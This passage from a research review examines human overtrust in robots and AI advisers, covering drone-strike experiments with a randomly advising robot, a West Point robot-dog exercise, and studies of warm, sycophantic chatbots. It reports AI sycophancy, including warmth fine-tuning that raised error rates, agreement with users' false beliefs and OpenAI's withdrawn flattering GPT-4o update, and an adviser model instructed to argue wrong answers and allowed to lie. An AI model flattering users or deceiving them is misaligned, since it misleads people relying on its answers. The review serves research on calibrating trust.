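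Bartkowski and colleagues suggest that a robot could deliberately break synchrony to make the user pay attention and reconsider a potentially harmful action, but they did not test this. If the robot broke synchrony only when it was more likely to be wrong, people could learn to judge its reliability from its timing.

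## Likeable robots in military tasks

The experiments on mimicry and synchrony did not establish whether a sociable machine leads people to accept more of its bad advice. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing this in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, which reports two preregistered experiments in which a robot gave random advice about simulated drone strikes. The second experiment varied how human the robot looked and behaved.

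### A drone strike with a random adviser

Each participant completed 12 missions with a self-piloting drone. On each mission, eight grey aerial images of buildings appeared for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemy fighters and four with a symbol for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had shown. They rated their confidence from 0 to 100, heard the robot's opinion, answered again and gave a second confidence rating. Finally, they fired a missile or withdrew.

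To make participants take the task seriously, Holbrook and colleagues showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. They also explained that enemies left alive would kill civilians, so participants could not protect the innocent just by refusing to fire.

The robot told participants that it could process such images but might make mistakes, and that the final decisions were theirs. It could not actually process images, and it disagreed with the participant's first answer on half of the missions, whether or not that answer was right.

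An adviser that works this way is right 50% of the time overall, but it is usually wrong when it disagrees with a participant, because it can then be right only if the participant was wrong. In Experiment 1, participants' first answers were right 72% of the time, so the robot was right in only about 28% of disagreements.

Experiment 1 involved 135 students. About half sat with a humanoid robot 1.75 metres tall, and the others saw a life-size projection of it. The robot turned towards the images as if studying them, gestured, changed its expression and commented on people's choices. It might say it was glad they agreed, or thank them for changing their minds.

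### How often people gave way

Students changed their answer in 58.3% of cases when the robot disagreed with them and in 1.2% when it agreed. Their decisions to fire or withdraw went against their first identification in 61.9% of disagreements. Whether the robot was physically present made no difference.

Accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% on the six missions where the robot disagreed. People almost always kept their first answer on the other six, so their accuracy over all 12 missions fell less, to about 63%.

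These figures imply that students accepted about 72% of the robot's correct disagreements and 53% of its incorrect ones. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, the rates were 34% and 20%. By the signal detection measures used earlier, the students distinguished good advice from bad about as well as the people in those datasets did ($d'$ of roughly 0.5 against 0.4), but they were much more willing to accept both kinds.

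The robot also affected students' confidence, which averaged 55 at the start. Students who kept their answer after the robot agreed gained 16 points, even though it agreed at random and so gave no evidence that they were right. Those who kept their answer after it disagreed lost about 9 points. Students who changed their answer after it disagreed had been less confident to begin with (49, compared with 66 among those who kept theirs), and they felt no more confident after switching.

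Experiment 2 repeated the task online with 423 American adults, whose average age was 42. They changed their answer in 67.3% of disagreements and 2.2% of agreements, and the shifts in confidence were similar.

The published results for Experiment 2 say that accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3% after disagreement, which doesn't fit the reversal rate of 67.3%. If people had reversed that share of their answers at random, their accuracy would have been about 45%. They should have done better than that, because they were more likely to reverse wrong answers than right ones. The true fall was therefore probably no more than 20 points, which is still large.

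### What human likeness added

Experiment 2 compared three robots. The first was the projected humanoid from Experiment 1. The second looked like a piece of equipment with cameras but had the same voice and made the same remarks. The third looked like the second, but after explaining the task aloud, it gave its verdicts in a text box and did not react to people's choices. The ratings in the table are on scales from 1 to 5.

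| Robot | Answers changed after disagreement | Human likeness | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, reacts to choices | 67.9% | 2.61 | 4.00 |
| Equipment, reacts to choices | 68.9% | 2.54 | 4.17 |
| Equipment, text verdicts only | 65.1% | 2.30 | 3.97 |

Even the plainest robot made people change about two-thirds of their answers by disagreeing with them. Adding a humanlike body and social remarks raised that share by 2.8 percentage points. Adding only the remarks raised it by 3.8 points, so the body seems to have contributed nothing.

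If the extra reversals fell evenly on right and wrong answers, the humanoid's social cues would make the team lose less than one correct answer in every 100 disagreements. On the same assumption, the team already lost about 20 in every 100 when the plainest robot disagreed.

Even the small difference may be noise. Holbrook and colleagues report a significant effect for the humanoid (p = .011), but they tested whether the gap in how often people changed their answers after disagreement versus agreement was wider with that robot. The result depends partly on how often people abandoned an answer the robot had just endorsed, which was rare and has little to do with accepting bad advice. A simple comparison of 67.9% with 65.1% gives a p of about .22, and accounting for the similarity of each person's six answers would weaken the evidence further. The data are compatible with anything from a slight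 decrease to an increase of about seven percentage points.

The experiment was also a weak test of likeability. People rated the humanoid only slightly more human than the plainest robot, and the three robots did not differ significantly in how likeable they seemed. All three had introduced themselves aloud in a conversational way. A robot with an unpleasant or blank manner might have produced a larger contrast.

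On the other hand, the reactive robots not only acted sociably but also repeated, just before each decision to fire, whether they agreed with the participant's latest answer. Any extra influence on that decision could have come from participants hearing the advice twice.

If the humanoid's manner had any effect, it may have worked through social pressure more than by making the robot seem competent. People who held firm against the humanoid lost 10.6 points of confidence, compared with 7.1 for the plainest robot. People who gave way gained only 2.6 points with the humanoid, compared with 6.8 for the plainest robot. If human likeness had made the robot seem more competent, those who took its advice should have felt surer than those who took the plainest robot's. Social pressure would make disagreement uncomfortable without making the advice more convincing.

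### Perceived intelligence

In both experiments, people who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to change their answers when it disagreed. In Experiment 2, participants also rated the robot's ability at this specific task as 3.8 out of 5 and their own as 2.9, and those who saw a larger gap in the robot's favour changed their answers more often. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people did so at least partly because they thought the robot was competent, not only because they wanted to conform.

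That is plausible, but participants gave these ratings after the task. Someone who had just changed several answers at a robot's request might call the robot intelligent to justify changing them. In Experiment 1, students rated the physical robot as slightly more intelligent than the projected one (4.09 against 3.86), but they did not follow it more often.

Human likeness did not significantly raise perceived intelligence, and the talking equipment scored highest on that measure. This result matters more for the hypothesis that people mistake friendliness for competence. People seem to have assumed that a machine built to read images could do so, largely regardless of its manner.

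### How far the results apply

The participants were students and members of the public, and the deaths were imaginary. Military training may make a difference. Defense One (2026) reports that in a separate aircraft-identification task, described in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), West Point cadets were less than half as likely as the general public to trust the AI when it was wrong.

The task also encouraged deference. The buildings looked the same whoever was inside, so participants had to recall a symbol rather than judge a threat. Once the symbol disappeared, they could check the robot's verdict only against their memory. An analyst who doubts a real target identification may be able to replay the video, ask for another sensor or wait. Holbrook and colleagues state that their task does not resemble military procedures.

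Participants also never found out which answers were right. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have inferred that the robot was faulty because it disagreed with them half the time, but that is weak evidence of a fault. Someone who is right 72% of the time and works with a robot that is right 90% of the time should expect to disagree with it on about a third of missions, if their errors are independent. Six disagreements in 12 missions are only about twice as likely with a robot that guesses as with that one. A person who believes they are guessing can learn nothing from the count, because they would expect to disagree with any robot half the time.

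The participants overtrusted the robot, because their trust exceeded its reliability, but they were not obviously foolish. Many felt unsure of their own answers, and the robot presented itself as fit for the job. The experiments show how much harm a confident-seeming robot can do when people doubt their own judgment. They don't show that people would keep deferring to it after seeing it fail.

### Human likeness in other tasks

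Human form may matter more when a robot has to lead someone or look after something. *Physical anthropomorphism (but not gender presentation) influences trust in household robots* (2025) asked people how far they would trust robots with belongings, passwords, pets and children. Participants reported less trust in a robot without a human form. According to The Debrief, this was mainly because it seemed less intelligent, less likeable and less alive. The study measured stated trust in a hypothetical robot, not reliance.

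Holbrook's laboratory also studies emergencies in virtual reality. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, describes a simulation in which a humanoid or less humanlike robot guides a participant around a university building and makes two obvious navigation errors. When a gunman attacks, the robot recommends hiding and then tries to lead the participant towards the gunman, away from exits that other people have used to escape. The robot has already told participants that they may go anywhere and use any exit, so they are free not to follow it.

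UC Merced's *How I AI* reports that the laboratory found people significantly more likely to follow humanoid robots than mechanical-looking ones. It gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. Holbrook recommends that designers avoid making robots too humanlike in some contexts, though the drone experiments alone would give that advice little support.

By contrast, Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) describes research suggesting that people may like a personable AI more but are more likely to obey one that sounds robotic. An expressive robot can also create expectations that it fails to meet. In an experiment described by George Mason University, people trusted an expressive robot less and became less willing to follow its recommendations after it violated social expectations.

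Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may trust whichever machine seems suited to the task, which could reconcile some of these findings. A human face would then help a robot that minds children or negotiates, but add little to one that classifies images. Most military decision aids are more like the image classifier.

### Cadets and a robot dog

Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, has no face and doesn't chat. Researchers brought it to a summer training exercise with 357 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. According to the Modern War Institute, the cadets could ignore Spot or give it spoken orders, such as to crouch behind a tree. A researcher steered it by remote control, though it appeared to obey by itself.

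Spot did well in one of the two missions, a raid on a group of buildings, and badly in the other, an attack through dense woods. During the raid, it scouted ahead, climbed stairs and set off a mine that would otherwise have caused a casualty. Many platoons that had been dismissive of it came to rely on it, although most waited until near the end. In the woods, it was noisy, struggled with the terrain and walked more slowly than the cadets. Some cadets had begun with high hopes (one compared it to the Terminator), but they soon abandoned the robot.

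After the exercise, 55 cadets who had worked with Spot rated its qualities and how much they trusted it. The table gives the correlation of each quality with trust.

| Quality | Correlation with trust | p |
|---|---|---|
| Likeability | .50 | < .001 |
| Perceived intelligence | .36 | .007 |
| Perceived safety | .32 | .016 |
| Resemblance to a living creature | .12 | .39 |
| Human likeness | −.08 | .54 |

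Likeability had the strongest link, but with 55 people the difference between .50 and .36 could easily be due to chance. The result for human likeness is weak evidence about humanoid robots, because cadets gave this robot dog low scores for it, and those scores varied too little to explain much.

The correlation of .50 doesn't show that cadets trusted Spot because they liked it, or that they trusted it too much. Perfectly calibrated trust could produce the same correlation, because cadets who saw Spot find a mine had good reason to like and trust it, while those who waited for it in the woods had good reason to do neither.

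The difference between missions could by itself produce a correlation between liking and trust. Suppose half of the cadets had seen Spot perform well and half had seen it perform badly, and that liking and trust had no other connection. If the two groups differed by one standard deviation in both liking and trust, the correlation across all the cadets would be .20. A correlation of .50 would require a difference of two standard deviations. The choice of mission alone probably doesn't explain the whole correlation, but Spot's usefulness also varied between squads on the same mission, which could explain more of it.

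*The Influence of Operator Trust on Human-Robot Interaction Within Teams* (2024), from the same project, found that people who trusted Spot's operator more also thought better of the robot, trusted it more and relied on it more. Some of the apparent liking for Spot may therefore have been confidence in its operator.

To detect miscalibration, researchers would have to control Spot's performance and its apparent likeability separately. They could have it miss a set share of the hazards on a course, give it a friendly or neutral manner, and count how often cadets walked into an area it had wrongly reported as clear. If cadets made this mistake more often with the friendly version, that would show that likeability had distorted their trust. The 55 questionnaires recorded how cadets felt about Spot, but not how much trust it deserved.

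### Do military teams need to bond with machines?

Johnson (2024), in *Is there a Human in the Machine?*, argues that teams of people and machines will need the qualities that human teams rely on, which he lists as "trust, acceptance, tolerance, and social connection". He thinks humanlike cues can help soldiers anticipate what a machine is about to do.

Johnson's earlier article, *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds* (2023), explains why soldiers may be especially prone to see machines as human. It draws on a theory by Epley and colleagues that people do this when human analogies come easily to mind, when they badly need to predict what something will do, and when they lack company. Soldiers who depend on an opaque system under fire may meet all three conditions.

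Johnson warns that soldiers who credit a machine with more intelligence than it has may become complacent about identifying targets or monitoring the battlefield. They may feel less responsible for the outcome and blame the machine when it fails. They may also think that their machine teammates deserve more protection than enemy soldiers do.

Johnson describes much of his 2023 discussion as speculative, and calls the evidence that human likeness leads to riskier behaviour and accidents anecdotal. He therefore opposes a ban on humanlike design and favours training, monitoring and regulation of interfaces. One of his examples is that drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and closer to the car in front. This shows that people can grow complacent about good equipment even when it does not seem human, so it does not support the claim that human likeness leads to riskier behaviour.

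His case for social connection also combines two needs that designers can meet separately. Soldiers need to know what a machine is doing and what it will do next, but a plain display or a consistent way of moving can show them this without their feeling close to it. Closeness also gives human comrades a reason to take risks for one another, but a robot doesn't need such a reason.

A better argument for likeability is that soldiers may refuse to try a machine that would help them. Government Executive's *Soldiers Don’t Trust Robot Battle Buddies. Can Virtual Training Fix That?* (2020) reports that in a survey of 800 Australian officer cadets and midshipmen, a significant majority said they would be unwilling to deploy alongside robots. Some West Point platoons never gave the robot Spot an order. They might have tried a more appealing robot and found out whether it was useful.

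A friendly manner could make soldiers more willing to try a robot, but it could also make them more likely to believe its next report. A good demonstration is safer because it shows soldiers what the robot can and can't do. The researchers at West Point had only a couple of minutes to introduce Spot, and most of the platoons that came to trust it did so after watching it work.

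## Warm, flattering and style-matching chatbots

The robots in the drone-strike experiments gave random advice, so a friendlier manner could not make the advice worse. But a chatbot's tone and answers come from the same language model, so training it to sound warmer can change how often it is right, as well as how readily people believe it.

### How training for warmth affects accuracy

The best evidence of a change in the model itself comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite them with more empathy, informality and validation, but the same meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned five 2024 models, GPT-4o and four with downloadable weights, by training them further on the rewritten replies until they produced that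 style by themselves. People who compared the outputs confirmed that the fine-tuned models sounded warmer.

The original and warm versions then answered the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia, with an average increase of 7.4 points.

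Ibrahim and colleagues also added personal remarks or mistaken beliefs to the questions. For example, a user might ask for the capital of France and add that they think it's London. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| What the message contained | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
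| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These figures come from separate statistical models, so small differences between rows mean little. But warmth clearly increased errors more when the user was sad or mistaken. The abstract gives the increase as 10 to 30 points, but only the averages for sad or mistaken users reach 10.

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever examples it uses. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so fine-tuning in general can't explain the harm. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the average rise in error rate from 7.4 points to 7.0. The cold replies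 may have differed from the warm ones in other ways, such as directness, though people trying to be warm are often less direct too.

On standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that the smallest model scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often. Most of them therefore seem to have kept their knowledge but used it less reliably in conversation. A developer who ran only the standard tests would probably miss the problem.

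Instructing a model to be warm, without fine-tuning it, had smaller and less consistent effects. But when users stated false beliefs, accuracy still fell by up to 14 points in one model and 12 in another.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two explanations. People often soften the truth to protect a relationship, so a model that learns from human writing may learn warmth and evasiveness together. Developers also train models on human ratings, and raters may prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one. Neither explanation implies that a warm model has to be inaccurate. Training on examples of kind but honest disagreement might preserve both warmth and accuracy, but the researchers did not test this.

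Warmth in these models is a sign of lower accuracy, whereas mimicry carries no information about competence. Of two versions of the same model, the warmer one is wrong more often, so a user who trusts it more because of its manner is making a mistake. This holds only within a model, and a warm new model can easily be more accurate than a blunt old one.

The extra errors are also hard to catch because many of them match what the user already thinks. Suppose an officer types that a radar track looks hostile, and the tool wrongly agrees. The officer may then become more confident in their judgment, as people in the drone experiments did when the robot happened to agree with them. Experiments that count how often people switch to a machine's answer would miss this harm, because the officer never switched.

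### Approval and accuracy

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had become "overly flattering or agreeable", and that optimising for users' short-term satisfaction had led to supportive but disingenuous responses (quoted in Sun and Wang, 2026, *Be Friendly, Not Friends*). Training a model on what users like can evidently make it flattering even if the developer doesn't intend this.

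Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested whether users like a less reliable model more. They tested GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions and with three different sets of instructions. The "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user gave it a good reason to change. The mildly sycophantic version was told to be supportive and avoid direct criticism, and the strongly sycophantic version was told to put agreement ahead of accuracy.

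All four versions scored 53% to 54% on a general knowledge test. But when a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, final accuracy was 82% for the objective version, 60% for the unmodified model, 45% for the mildly sycophantic version and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one.

Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions, such as whether to adopt a four-day working week, with one of these versions. They trusted the objective version less than the unmodified model (3.73 against 4.26 out of 5) and found it less respectful and satisfying than any of the others. But they didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the unmodified model, perhaps because that model was already quite sycophantic. On test questions where a neutral model would match the user's stated view half the time, it matched that view 72% to 80% of the time.

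These results give a developer who trains on user ratings a reason to choose the unmodified model over the objective one, but no reason to make it more flattering. However, Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and trust in different tasks. The policy questions had no correct answers, so participants could not see a model abandon a correct answer. The instructions also changed the model's tone as well as how much it agreed with users, so people may have disliked the objective version's bluntness rather than its independence.

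In a second experiment, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the four versions. The quality of the final emails did not differ significantly, so there was no clear sign that the objective version helped people less.

### Accepting a warm chatbot's mistakes

Whether warmth makes people accept more errors is a separate question. Testing it requires a chatbot whose tone varies while its accuracy stays fixed. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) built such a chatbot in *The Decision to Verify*. In their experiment, 199 people each answered six multiple-choice questions with four options. The chatbot gave each person an answer to every question, three right and three wrong. For example, when asked which single man-eating animal had caused the most deaths, it could wrongly name a mosquito instead of a tigress that lived in Nepal and India.

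The warm version gave the same answers as the neutral version but added emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" People could check any answer with a web search or another source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

Chatbot warmth roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with wrong answers (b = 0.72 in log-odds, p = .030; odds ratio 95% CI 1.1 to 3.9). For a typical participant and question, the published estimates imply that agreement rose from about 35% to 53%.

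Warmth did not significantly change whether people checked the answers. Checking depended mostly on the person, as 82 people visited a website other than an AI tool for every question and 63 never did. Yazan and colleagues therefore call warmth's influence indirect. In their view, a wrong answer that conflicts with other sources makes people uncertain, and warmth then nudges them towards the chatbot without their noticing. Only seven people mentioned warmth when they explained their decisions, and four of those viewed it negatively.

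That explanation predicts that warmth matters mainly when the chatbot is wrong, but the estimated effect was nearly the same for right answers (b = 0.66), though it just missed significance (p = .057). The estimate implies that a typical participant accepted about 85% of right answers from the warm chatbot, compared with about 75% from the neutral one. In signal detection terms, participants' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones hardly changed ($d'$ was about 1.1 with the neutral chatbot and 1.0 with the warm one), while their criterion for accepting an answer loosened by about 0.4. Warmth seems to have made people more willing to agree in general, as one would expect from a cue that carries no information about whether an answer is right.

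The evidence isn't strong, though. When Yazan and colleagues analysed right and wrong answers together, warmth did not significantly affect agreement with the chatbot (p = .077). It also did not significantly reduce people's accuracy, even on questions where the chatbot was wrong (p = .35). Each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. Extra agreement with wrong answers therefore does not necessarily lead to an equal number of extra mistakes.

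The statistical adjustments are another problem. Yazan and colleagues controlled for how hard participants thought each question was for the chatbot and how much they trusted chatbots generally, but measured both after participants had seen the warm or neutral answers. If warmth made the chatbot seem more capable, these adjustments would hide part of the effect of warmth.

A colder comparison chatbot might also have produced a larger difference, since people rated the neutral one 4.8 out of 7 for warmth and the warm one 5.7.

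Warmth can do more harm when it affects the model and the user at the same time. Suppose a neutral chatbot is wrong on 20% of questions, and a user accepts 35% of its wrong answers. The user then accepts a wrong answer on 7% of questions. If training for warmth raises the chatbot's error rate by 7.4 points, that figure rises to 9.6%. If the user also accepts 53% of the wrong answers instead of 35%, it reaches 14.5%, about double the original rate. This is only an illustration, since the inputs come from different models and questions, but it suggests that testing a model alone, or testing users with its accuracy held fixed, could understate the harm.

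### Praise, agreement and suspicion

Flatterers usually praise people and agree with them at the same time. Sun and Wang separated the two in an experiment with 224 people, who discussed self-driving cars with an agent based on GPT-4o. The agent either complimented the participant or kept a neutral, professional tone. It also either adopted the participant's opinion or kept presenting both sides. Participants then rated how authentic the agent seemed, and the table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

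| Tone | Agreed with the participant | Presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement was associated with higher authenticity when the agent's tone was neutral and lower authenticity when the agent also paid compliments (p = .033 for the difference between the two patterns). Sun and Wang then used a mediation analysis to link authenticity to trust, and concluded that agreeing with users raises trust in a neutral agent and lowers it in one that pays compliments.

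That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Sun and Wang do not give the average trust ratings for the four groups, so it is unclear whether overall trust rose or fell in any of them. Even for authenticity, the published standard errors imply that neither the gain with a neutral tone (p ≈ .19) nor the loss with a complimentary tone (p ≈ .09) would be significant by itself.

Agreement also made people less irritated and resistant (p = .004), and compliments made the agent seem more like a social presence (p = .01). In the mediation analyses, both changes were associated with greater trust in the agent's knowledge and reliability. An agent that praised and agreed might therefore have lost some trust by seeming fake but regained it through these two effects.

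The participants' comments make the backfire plausible. Twenty-six people expressed scepticism about the agent that praised and agreed with them, and one of them compared it to a "yes man". A man whose agent agreed with him in a neutral tone did not think it was programmed to agree, because "I was making good points". For a decision aid, quiet agreement may be more dangerous than obvious flattery because users can mistake it for independent confirmation. A military tool is also much more likely to sound professional than gushing.

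None of this tested whether people would accept a factual error, since opinions about self-driving cars can't be checked against a right answer. A few other experiments come closer to measuring consequences. Naveed and Fain summarise studies in which sycophantic chatbots made people more certain they were right in personal conflicts and more extreme in their political attitudes. In another experiment, on a technical task, a sycophantic assistant made it harder for novices to correct their misconceptions.

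Flattery may influence people even when they recognize it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people used the same version of GPT-4o, instructed to treat users' actions as reasonable and justified. Only the label above the chat differed between groups, and one label disclosed the sycophancy. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them, so a drop in rated trust doesn't necessarily mean that people have become harder to sway.

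### Copying how a user writes or speaks

Matching a user's writing style is a subtler way to build rapport than praising them, and the closest equivalent in text to copying someone's head movements. *The Adaptation Paradox* (Brandt and Wang, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 162 people chatted with a companion chatbot for ten minutes. One version kept a friendly and moderately formal style throughout. The other analysed small words, such as pronouns and articles, in the user's last five messages and adjusted its style before every reply. If the user wrote casually, it was instructed to be more casual.

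People found the adjusting version less satisfying (p = .009) and less personal (p = .046) than the fixed version. Their trust ratings were also lower, though not significantly (p = .056). They even thought the fixed version had adapted to them more (4.14 against 3.74 out of 5). Brandt and Wang suggest that constant adjustments made the chatbot seem to lack a stable personality, but they did not test this directly.

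The chat logs suggest that this was a poor test of mimicry. On average, the adjusting version did not match users' style significantly better than the fixed version. It only kept the match from declining as the conversation went on. The experiment therefore compared a steady style with a shifting one more than it compared mimicry with no mimicry.

The fixed version may well have been copying people's style too. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had sixteen models continue human conversations. The models generally matched the previous speaker's style more closely than a random reply would, and often matched the length and wording of the previous turn more closely than the original human reply had. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions tended to copy less. If ordinary chatbots already copy their users' style, adding more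 copying may gain little, and deliberate adjustments could just make the chatbot seem erratic.

Copying can also go wrong when the style belongs to a social group. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) studied sociolects, which are ways of speaking associated with particular groups. They recruited 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of Queer slang. Participants watched short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of someone's watch. On each question, they could use an AI agent's suggestion or work out the answer themselves. Each participant had one agent that used standard American English and one that used their own group's sociolect.

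Speakers of African American English accepted slightly more suggestions from the standard-English agent (0.12 standard deviations) and trusted it slightly more (0.19 standard deviations). Some described the agent that used African American English as unnatural or mocking. Speakers of Queer slang felt a stronger sense of social presence with the slang-using agent, but neither their acceptance of suggestions (p = .09) nor their trust differed significantly between the agents. Feeling that an agent is good company evidently doesn't always lead people to trust it more or follow more of its suggestions.

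These results fit Hale and Hamilton's view that people like being copied only where they would expect it. They are less informative about calibration, because Basoah and colleagues did not separate right suggestions from wrong ones when counting how often people accepted them.

### The extroverted financial adviser

Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that people trust a charming chatbot more even when its guidance is worse. The experiment's results are less clear-cut than this claim suggests.

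Thirty-one people each used two versions of an adviser built on a small language model. One was extroverted, agreeable and open, but low in conscientiousness. The other was conscientious but reserved, and high in neuroticism. Participants played investors with particular goals, discussed four shares with each adviser and ranked the shares. An expert had already scored how well each share suited each investor.

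Participants' rankings matched the expert's less closely after they used the extroverted adviser (a correlation of 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement) than after they used the conscientious one (0.26). Yet they were more willing to use the extroverted adviser (5.46 against 4.89 out of 7, p = .005).

Ratings of trust differed much less. Participants were about equally content to rely on either adviser (5.15 for the extrovert against 5.04, p = .60) and equally confident that it knew its subject (6.08 against 5.96, p = .54). They were significantly more content to rely on the extrovert only in cases where both advisers had understood the investor's preferences reasonably well (p = .034).

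The evidence of worse advice is weak too. Correlations vary widely by chance when there are only four shares to rank, and a gap of 0.14 is within what chance would produce with about 30 people. The rankings also depend on how participants interpreted the advice as well as on its quality. Even if the extroverted chatbot did give worse advice, its charm might not be the cause, because its instructions also made it less conscientious.

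A companion experiment with 29 other people is a better test of whether trust follows quality. Takayanagi and colleagues compared an adviser that used what it had learned about the investor's preferences with one that did not. Participants' rankings were closer to the expert's with the first adviser (0.31 against 0.11), but they rated both advisers' knowledge at 5.69 out of 7. When the first adviser had misunderstood the preferences, participants' rankings tended to run opposite to the expert's (−0.23). The sample is small, but there is little sign that these users could tell a good adviser from a poor one. Lee and See described this problem as poor resolution, and it appeared here even though the advisers did not differ in charm.

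### Which results concern wrong advice

Most of these studies measured how people felt about a chatbot, not whether they followed it when it was wrong. The table lists the studies that compared different conversational styles and shows what each found about trust and acceptance.

| Study | What varied | Rated trust | Acceptance of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yazan and colleagues | Warm or neutral tone | Not compared between tones | More agreement with wrong answers; similar but non-significant rise for right ones |
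| Basoah and colleagues | Standard English or the user's sociolect | Lower with African American English; no clear difference with Queer slang | Lower with African American English; no clear difference with Queer slang; right and wrong suggestions not separated |
| Sun and Wang | Praise and agreement | Linked to how authentic the agent seemed | Not measured |
| Naveed and Fain | Objective, unmodified or sycophantic | Lower for the objective version than for the unmodified model | Not measured |
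| Brandt and Wang | Fixed or adjusting style | No significant difference | Not measured |
| Takayanagi and colleagues | Extroverted or conscientious adviser | No significant difference overall | Not measured directly |

Only Yazan and colleagues recorded how often people accepted wrong answers from a warmer agent that was no more accurate. Their result supports the concern about friendly agents, but it is a single finding with a p-value of .03.

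The other studies suggest that a friendly manner is most likely to raise trust when users take it as sincere, as with agreement in a neutral tone. It tends to lower trust when users notice something wrong, such as constant compliments from an agent that never disagrees, a style that keeps shifting, or a dialect that sounds like mockery. Trust can also fall when a chatbot is more independent, as the objective version was, so lower trust does not always mean that users have spotted a real fault.

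Researchers could now test both effects together by giving users the original and warm versions of the same model and letting each make its own mistakes. Users would give their own answer first, so researchers could count how often they switched from a right answer to the chatbot's wrong one and how often they kept a wrong answer because the chatbot agreed with it. The second kind of error matters most for sycophancy, and none of the experiments in the table counted it.

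## An adviser that is always wrong

A friendly agent might gain some unearned trust at first and then lose it as people see its mistakes. Few of the experiments described so far could detect this, because participants in most of them were never told which advice had been wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, by Jones, Bergen and colleagues, reports four preregistered experiments on whether people learn from an AI adviser's record.

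### Five conversations

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. Many of the right answers are counterintuitive. For example, a bathtub full to the brim won't overflow when a block of ice floating in it melts. In a pilot test, people got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing.

Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text and answered them again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to lie. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant. Whatever its accuracy, it agreed with the participant in two of these conversations and disagreed in the other two, so an accurate adviser was no more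 agreeable than an inaccurate one. In the fifth conversation it disagreed with every participant, and the main measure was how often people switched to its answer.

In Experiment 1, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation. The fifth question was one they felt unsure about. The adviser persuaded 95% of students if it had been right every time before, 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% if it had always been wrong. In Experiment 2, 128 students had the same conversations but never saw the correct answers. The three rates were almost identical, at 90%, 88% and 89%.

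Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. The fifth question was now one that the student had answered correctly, with about 95% confidence on average, so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer. Instead of a conversation, some students got a one-line hint that named an answer. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer.

| Adviser's earlier record | Conversation, feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, feedback | Hint, no feedback |
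|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

With feedback, the adviser's record made a large difference in conversations (p < .001). Without feedback, the always-wrong adviser persuaded more people than the always-right one, but the difference was not significant (p = .35). With roughly 50 people in each group, the data are compatible with the always-wrong adviser being between 10 percentage points less persuasive and 30 points more persuasive. This is evidence that people failed to tell the bad adviser from the good one, but not good evidence that they preferred the bad one.

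The 67% is the share of people who accepted a wrong answer from an adviser that had always been right before. Feedback protected people from a bad adviser, but it also made them more likely to accept a good adviser's first mistake. It was reasonable for these students to give way, since the adviser had just been right four times out of four and people's confidence in their own answers was a poor guide. Across the experiment's questions, about 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The students' trust matched the adviser's record, but it did not drop when the adviser gave its one wrong answer.

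### Is trust only lost?

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and is lost rather than gained. In Experiment 4, where everyone received feedback, people accepted the AI's answer 83% of the time when it disagreed with them in the first conversation. By the fifth conversation, the rate was 90% for an AI with a perfect record and 55% for one that had been right half the time. The rise to 90% was not significant.

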